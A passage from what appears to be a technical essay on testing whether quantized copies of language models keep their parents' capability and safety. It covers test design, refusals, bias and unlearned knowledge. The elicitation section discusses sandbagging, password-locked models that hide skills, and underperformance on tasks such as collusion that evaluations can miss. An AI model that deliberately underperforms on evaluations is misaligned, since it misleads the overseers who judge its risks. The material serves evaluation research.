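Jang and colleagues suggest that quantization mostly changes choices that were already close. A small disturbance can change which tool the model calls when the parent gives two tools nearly equal probability, but not when it gives the right tool a much higher probability. This fits their finding that only 3 of the copy's 1,646 wrong-tool calls named a tool that the parent had never wrongly called. They did not record the models' probabilities, so they could not check directly whether the choices were close.

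Quantization can do more damage on inputs that produce outlier activations. The model multiplies each weight by an activation, so a weight error of 0.02 adds 0.01 to the result when the activation is 0.5 and 1.0 when it is 50. Rounding the activations adds further error, because values that share a scale with a large one are rounded more coarsely. *K2-Horizon* attributes its NVFP4 loss to this rounding. With the same 4-bit weights, the average of three benchmarks fell by 0.74 points with 4-bit activations, fell by 0.07 with 8-bit ones and rose by 0.75 with 16-bit ones. But the evidence is weak, because the 8-bit and 16-bit results differ by 0.82 points, more than the 0.74-point loss being explained.

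Calibration text may also favour some tasks. A sample of English web pages used to calibrate GPTQ or AWQ may contain little mathematics, Polish or tool use. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of coding models whose 4-bit integer copy was calibrated on 128 long agent sessions. It reports only marginal losses for the final copies, but without a second copy calibrated on ordinary text, there is no way to tell how much the choice helped.

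Calibration text and activation rounding cannot explain the 59-point loss on OneRuler, because NF4 uses no calibration text and Mekala and colleagues left the activations in 16 bits. They suggest that rounding errors build up in the model's encoding of word positions over a long text, but they did not test this.

### Composing a battery

A battery made up mostly of short questions can pass while a small group of long tasks fails badly. Here is an invented result for 4,000 items:

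| Part | Items | Lost | Gained | Net loss | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short multiple choice | 3,800 | 160 | 152 | 0.2 | −0.6 to 1.0 |
| Long tasks | 200 | 40 | 10 | 15.0 | 9.5 to 20.5 |
| All items | 4,000 | 200 | 162 | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1.7 |

The quantized copy is equivalent to its parent within 2 points across all items, but it has lost at least 9.5 points on long tasks. Long tasks make up only 5% of the battery, so a 15-point loss on them lowers the overall score by 0.75 points.

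The weights should reflect how people will use the model, not how many questions each benchmark happens to contain. If part k has weight w_k, with weights that add up to 1, then

weighted loss = Σ w_k × d_k  and  SE² = Σ w_k² × SE_k².

If long tasks make up 30% of expected use, the weighted loss in the example is 4.6 points, with an interval of 2.9 to 6.4, and the copy clearly fails. In a safety evaluation, the weight of each type of task should depend on its relevance to the decision rather than its share of expected use. If the dangerous capability requires long sequences of actions, short questions may deserve no weight.

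For a given total number of items, a weighted average is most precise when each part's size is proportional to its weight times the square root of its discordance rate. If short questions have a weight of 70% and a discordance rate of 8%, and long tasks have a weight of 30% and a discordance rate of 25%, an undamaged copy has an 80% chance of passing at a 2-point margin with about 1,470 short questions and 1,120 long tasks. If a long task costs 25 times as much to run as a short question, dividing the long tasks' share by √25 lowers the total cost by about a third. The battery then needs about 4,020 short questions and 610 long tasks for the same chance of passing.

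Even this weighted average would allow a loss of 6.7 points on long tasks if the short questions lost nothing. A part that matters on its own therefore needs its own margin and must pass separately, as with the separate benchmarks in the controlled comparisons. At 25% discordance, giving an undamaged copy an 80% chance of passing takes about 5,350 long tasks with a 2-point margin and about 860 with a 5-point margin. The smallest margin that gives the same chance is 10.3 points with 200 tasks and 15.5 points with Terminal-Bench's 89. A tester who can't run more tasks should publish the interval for the long part and claim equivalence only for the short part.

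The long-context part of the test also has to resemble the intended use. A model that will read 128,000-token documents in Polish needs test items of that length in Polish. The test's limits on tokens, time and failed calls should match those in actual use, and every unfinished answer should count as a failure.

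## What equal battery scores show about elicited capability

Even a tester who weights long tasks properly and runs enough of them learns only how two models performed under one set of conditions. Equal scores imply equal capability only if the battery leaves the same amount of ability unused in both models. Call the unused part the shortfall: the points that better prompts, tools or training would have added. Then

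loss of capability = net loss + (parent's shortfall − copy's shortfall).

An equivalence test bounds only the net loss in score in the setup used. Suppose that loss is between −1 and +2 points, but a better setup would have raised the parent's score by 15 points and the copy's by 8. The loss of capability is then between 6 and 9 points, and running more items in the original setup would not reveal it.

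### Floors and ceilings

A parent that solves 3% of a battery can't lose more than 3 points, so its copy meets a 5-point margin however much quantization has damaged it. If the parent solves 12 of 400 tasks and the copy solves none, the net loss is 3.0 points, with a 90% interval of 1.6 to 4.4. That interval is within the margin, so the two models count as equivalent even though the copy has lost all the capability the battery measured in the parent.

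At the other extreme, the copy of a parent that scores 98% has plenty of room to fall, but the tasks are so easy that a weakened model still solves nearly all of them. Item response theory, which exam boards use to compare tests of different difficulty, offers a simple model of both cases. It sets the log-odds of a right answer equal to the test-taker's ability minus the item's difficulty. If quantization lowers ability by 0.3 on that scale, and all items in a battery are equally difficult, the scores change as follows:

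| Parent's score | Copy's score | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | 97.3% | 0.7 |
| 50.0% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
| 3.0% | 2.2% | 0.8 |

The same quantization damage causes a score drop well within a 2-point margin on a very easy or very hard battery, but far beyond it on one of medium difficulty. Singh accounted for this when he preregistered his GPTQ and AWQ experiment, choosing the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 over the 1-billion one because the smaller model's mathematics scores would have been near the floor.

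A tester can also choose the items, for example by keeping those that the parent solves in 20% to 80% of several trial runs. The trial runs have to be separate from the comparison run. Otherwise the tester keeps some items that the parent solved by luck, and the copy looks worse than it is.

### Ability that prompts do not bring out

*The Elicitation Game* shows how far the capability a tester elicits can fall short of what a model can do. No prompt recovered the coding skill of its most resistant password-locked models. Activation steering also failed, even on the multiple-choice questions, where prompts had worked. Hofstätter and colleagues found signs that combining techniques helps, and they recommend fine-tuning whenever testers have the access to do it.

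If someone quantized one of the models that prompts could not unlock, the parent and the copy would both fail the coding tasks, and their matching scores would not show whether the hidden skill had survived. Fine-tuning both models could reveal a difference.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out what a tester has to believe before treating a score as a limit on what a model will do. The post names three reasons why a model might perform below its ability:

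- It deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging.
- It has an aversion to harmful tasks, which might emerge even in a model trained only to be helpful.
- It imitates how a person would do the task when another strategy would suit it better.

A developer who relies on prompting has to list the plausible causes of this kind, then argue that training the model to help with every request has removed most of them and that the rest are unlikely.

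Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself relies on different assumptions. A model that would underperform on the test tasks must also underperform on the training tasks, and training must stop it from underperforming on both. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If a model underperforms only on collusion, and collusion is one of the test tasks, the underperformance will go undetected. Training on human demonstrations can also fail if the model's best strategy differs from the human one. For example, on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human experts did.

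Quantization might change how much of a model's ability prompting brings out. For example, if rounding weakens the model's tendency to avoid harmful tasks, prompting will bring out more of the copy's ability than of the parent's, which could hide a loss of skill.

The direct check is to fine-tune both models on the same training tasks and repeat the paired test on new ones. The tester can fine-tune a 4-bit copy without unpacking it by freezing its weights and training a small set of added ones, and can do the same with the parent. Results vary slightly between fine-tuning runs, so the comparison needs several runs per model. If both models rise from 40% to 70%, their original scores were well below what they could do, and the scores after training are the better guide to capability.

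### Prompts and scoring rules

Small choices in the test software can change a score more than quantization does. In the clearest case, a strict answer filter more than halved one unquantized model's GSM8K score. The filter rejected 617 of 1,000 responses, but a separate answer extractor marked 336 of those as correct.

In a follow-up, Singh changed one setting at a time on the same unquantized model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The reference setup used the model's chat template (the markers that separate the turns of a conversation) and the lenient filter. With this setup, the model scored 57.5% on 200 GSM8K questions and 41.5% on 400 MMLU questions. The intervals below come from applying the paired formula to his counts.

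| Benchmark | Change of setup | Lost | Gained | Discordance | Net loss | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Worked examples as separate turns | 30 | 18 | 24.0% | 6.0 | 0.3 to 11.7 |
| GSM8K | Strict answer filter | 91 | 0 | 45.5% | 45.5 | 39.7 to 51.3 |
| GSM8K | No chat template | 42 | 22 | 32.0% | 10.0 | 3.5 to 16.5 |
| GSM8K | All of the software's defaults | 38 | 22 | 30.0% | 8.0 | 1.7 to 14.3 |
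| MMLU | No chat template | 33 | 51 | 21.0% | −4.5 | −8.3 to −0.7 |

For comparison, the results of the model's ten 4-bit copies differed from their parent's on an average of 28.7% of the same GSM8K questions and 19.9% of the MMLU ones. Turning off the chat template therefore changed slightly more results than quantization did on both benchmarks. The experiment covers one small model, and larger models' results may change less.

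The evidence on prompt wording is weaker. Zhuang and colleagues found swings of 2 to 10 points on MMLU, but these amount to only one to five answers. They also cite Sclar and colleagues, who reported swings of up to 76 points from formatting alone.

Giving both models the same prompt and filter removes most of this variation, but a bad filter can still hide a loss. The measured score is the share of questions the model solves multiplied by the share of its correct answers that the filter accepts. Suppose a parent solves 60% of the questions and the filter accepts 40% of its correct answers, while the copy solves 50% and the filter accepts 48%. Both models score 24%, although the copy solves 10 percentage points fewer of the questions. To catch this, the tester can report how many answers the filter rejected for each model and read a sample of them.

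### When each model should get its own setup

Testing both models with the same setup isolates the effect of quantization. It is also the right test for a customer who plans to swap the copy into an existing product and keep the prompts. But those prompts may suit the parent better, especially if someone developed them on the parent. A safety evaluator who wants to know what a determined user could get from the copy should search for the prompts and tools that work best with it.

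In a fair comparison of the two models at their best, the tester gives both the same search budget, chooses each model's setup on practice tasks, and measures it on tasks not used in the search. Suppose twenty prompts are equally good and their practice scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest score will overstate that prompt's true performance by about 5.6 points on average. A tester who tries twenty prompts on the parent but only one on the copy, and reports the practice scores, will therefore find a loss of about that size on average even if the copy performs as well as the parent.

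The two designs can give different results. If the copy loses 4 points with the parent's prompts but none with its own, it still has the skill, though users will have to rewrite their prompts to use it.

### Refusals, bias and truthfulness

A quantized model can keep its accuracy while becoming more willing to help with harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 quantized copies of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine copies, a text-quality score improved or fell by at most 2 points, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 10 points. Seven of those nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. The table shows five examples.

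| Copy | Change in quality | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Mistral-7B, GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 2-bit llama.cpp format | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Refusal rates were much steadier in the llama.cpp copies with 5 to 8 bits, never moving by more than 2.7 points. An unreliable judge probably doesn't explain the large drops. When a second model, Claude Sonnet 4, was used to relabel 11,470 responses, its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the flagged results changed.

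A more serious weakness is that the AWQ and GPTQ copies probably ran in different software from the models they were compared with, since the row counts imply that all the baselines came from the llama.cpp series. A difference in chat templates could lower refusals by itself. A 4-bit copy of a 1-billion-parameter model also gained 8 points in quality, which suggests that something besides precision changed. The quality measure compares the wording of answers with reference texts, which is a weaker check than a battery of solved tasks.

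Kadadekar stresses that, for all 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. With six models, a pair of unrelated measures would show both signs 97% of the time. The result supports the conclusion that quality doesn't predict safety, but it isn't evidence that the relationship truly differs between models.

Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared Qwen3-4B with its quantized copies, using 300 items per test. At 4 bits, the score on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, rose by 0.4 points. The model complied with 53.7% of requests for deceptive behaviour, up from 42.7%, an increase of 11.0 points (4.3 to 17.7 if the scores are treated as unpaired). Compliance with unsafe requests rose by 4.3 points (−0.7 to 9.3), which could be chance. Scores for following explicit instructions fell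 by only 1.0 point (−4.1 to 6.1), so a battery that tested only this skill might have missed the change in deception. However, success on ordinary user requests fell by 8.3 points, so the model had also lost some general ability.

When their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was quantized to 4 bits, its measured compliance with unsafe requests rose by 20.9 points, but the share of its responses that were repetitive and incoherent also rose, from 3% to 42%, so a broken copy can look like an unsafe one. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 3.0 points while its score on HumanEval, the programming test, fell by 32.3. A stable score on a truthfulness test that only ranks fixed answers is therefore poor evidence that a model still answers truthfully in its own words.

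Overall bias scores can stay level while many individual answers change. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) paired the responses of ten models with those of 50 quantized copies on 13 bias tests. Up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased on tests whose overall score showed no significant change. The 21% comes from a test that scores only the last reply of a five-turn conversation, where rerunning the same model might also change many answers. Answers the parent was unsure of switched 3 to 11 times as often as confident ones. Within a single model, bias worsened by as much as 18.6% for one social group and improved by as much as 14.1% for another. Those two figures are the extremes of many comparisons, so they are probably inflated by chance.

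Other safeguards have survived extreme compression. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B down to 1.13 bits per weight. At every quantized level, the model refused about 98% of directly harmful requests and avoided the biased option in about 97% of ambiguous multiple-choice questions. Its capability still declined, with its score on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, falling from 95.2% to 87.7% at the lowest precision.

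Ferrara also asked open-ended questions in eight languages. An independent judge found stereotypes in 23.8% of the answers at 4 bits and 26.6% at one bit. In the abstract, Ferrara calls increased bias the main side effect of quantization, but the results don't establish an increase. With 320 questions at each level, the unpaired interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 8.4. The comparison also starts at 4 bits, so it doesn't show how the copies differ from the 16-bit parent.

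Because these results vary so much, a developer can't infer a copy's refusal rate from its accuracy or bit width. The paired test also works for refusals, with each harmful request as an item and each refusal as a success. If one model refuses and the other doesn't on 5% of requests, and quantization has no true effect on the refusal rate, about 770 requests give an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point drop.

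Refusals can distort capability scores too. Suppose a parent refuses 20% of the tasks in a dangerous-capability battery and solves half of the rest, for a score of 40.0%. A copy that refuses 5% and solves 42% of the rest scores 39.9%. The scores are nearly identical, but the copy is less skilled and less cautious. Counting refusals separately from failed attempts shows both changes.

### Knowledge that unlearning had suppressed

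Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model by unlearning, which is further training that lowers the model's performance on a chosen subject. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that unlearning tends to hide the knowledge rather than erase it, and that a little unrelated fine-tuning can bring it back. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the model developer Z.AI produced the framework together.

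Quantization can restore knowledge that unlearning suppressed, without any further training. Unlearning methods often change the weights only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can undo the change. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.29 and the grid points are 0.10 apart, both values round to 0.30, so the quantized copy stores the same number it would have stored without unlearning. The risk is greater at low precision, because an 8-bit grid over the same range has points about 0.0055 apart and keeps the two values distinct.

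A non-inferiority test would pass a copy that has regained suppressed knowledge, because it checks only for losses. The developer also needs to set an upper limit on gains, measured on questions about the suppressed subject. Although an unlearned parent that scores near chance is a poor baseline for detecting losses, it works well for detecting gains because its copy's score has plenty of room to rise. These questions need to be judged separately, because even a large recovery on a few of them would barely move the overall score. If the developer still has the model from before unlearning, a quantized copy of it is a useful positive control because it shows what full recovery would look like.

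### Equivalence claims in risk assessment and regulation

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the means can retrain it. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to assess the capability that a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning, and to treat ordinary test results as only a lower bound on the worst case. Equal scores for parent and copy under ordinary prompts don't show how capable either would be after fine-tuning. If the parent's weights are also public, a loss of capability in the copy offers little reassurance, because a capable attacker can use whichever model is stronger.

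An accurate copy may even add to the risk. According to the framework, the largest open models are hard to misuse partly because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power. A 4-bit copy needs about a quarter of the memory for its weights, so if it keeps the parent's dangerous capabilities, more people can use them. Under the framework, developers should repeat the affected tests after a material change to the training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release. That list doesn't include precision, although the framework includes quantization among the modifications that safeguards should withstand.

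A claim that two models are equivalent can have regulatory consequences under the European Union's code for general-purpose AI. Developers may use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act, although the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) says that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance. The code's safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website says that developers should publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is needed to reduce risk, unless the model is "similarly safe or safer". A secondary account, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, adds that similar safety can also excuse a developer from independent external evaluation, and that it is judged partly by comparable benchmark performance.

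*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with a developer that trains three sizes of model together, shows that the largest is safe, and applies similar mitigations to a smaller one. The case of a quantized copy of an evaluated parent seems even simpler because the copy comes from the same training.

A developer who relies on the exemption should define "comparable" with a number. Suppose a parent solves 38 of 100 dangerous-capability tasks and its copy solves 40, and on 10 of the tasks one model succeeds where the other fails. Although the scores are close, the 90% interval for the change runs from a 3-point loss to a 7-point gain. The developer should state before the test how large a gain would matter, and then show that the interval's upper limit is below that size.

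The comparison also needs strong elicitation. The code's Appendix 3.2, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires methods that are at least state of the art and match the capabilities of potential misusers. Its examples include fine-tuning, tools and extra computing time. A quick benchmark run with default prompts falls well short of that standard.

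The copy also needs its own refusal test before the developer can call it similarly safe, because rounding may have weakened the parent's mitigations.
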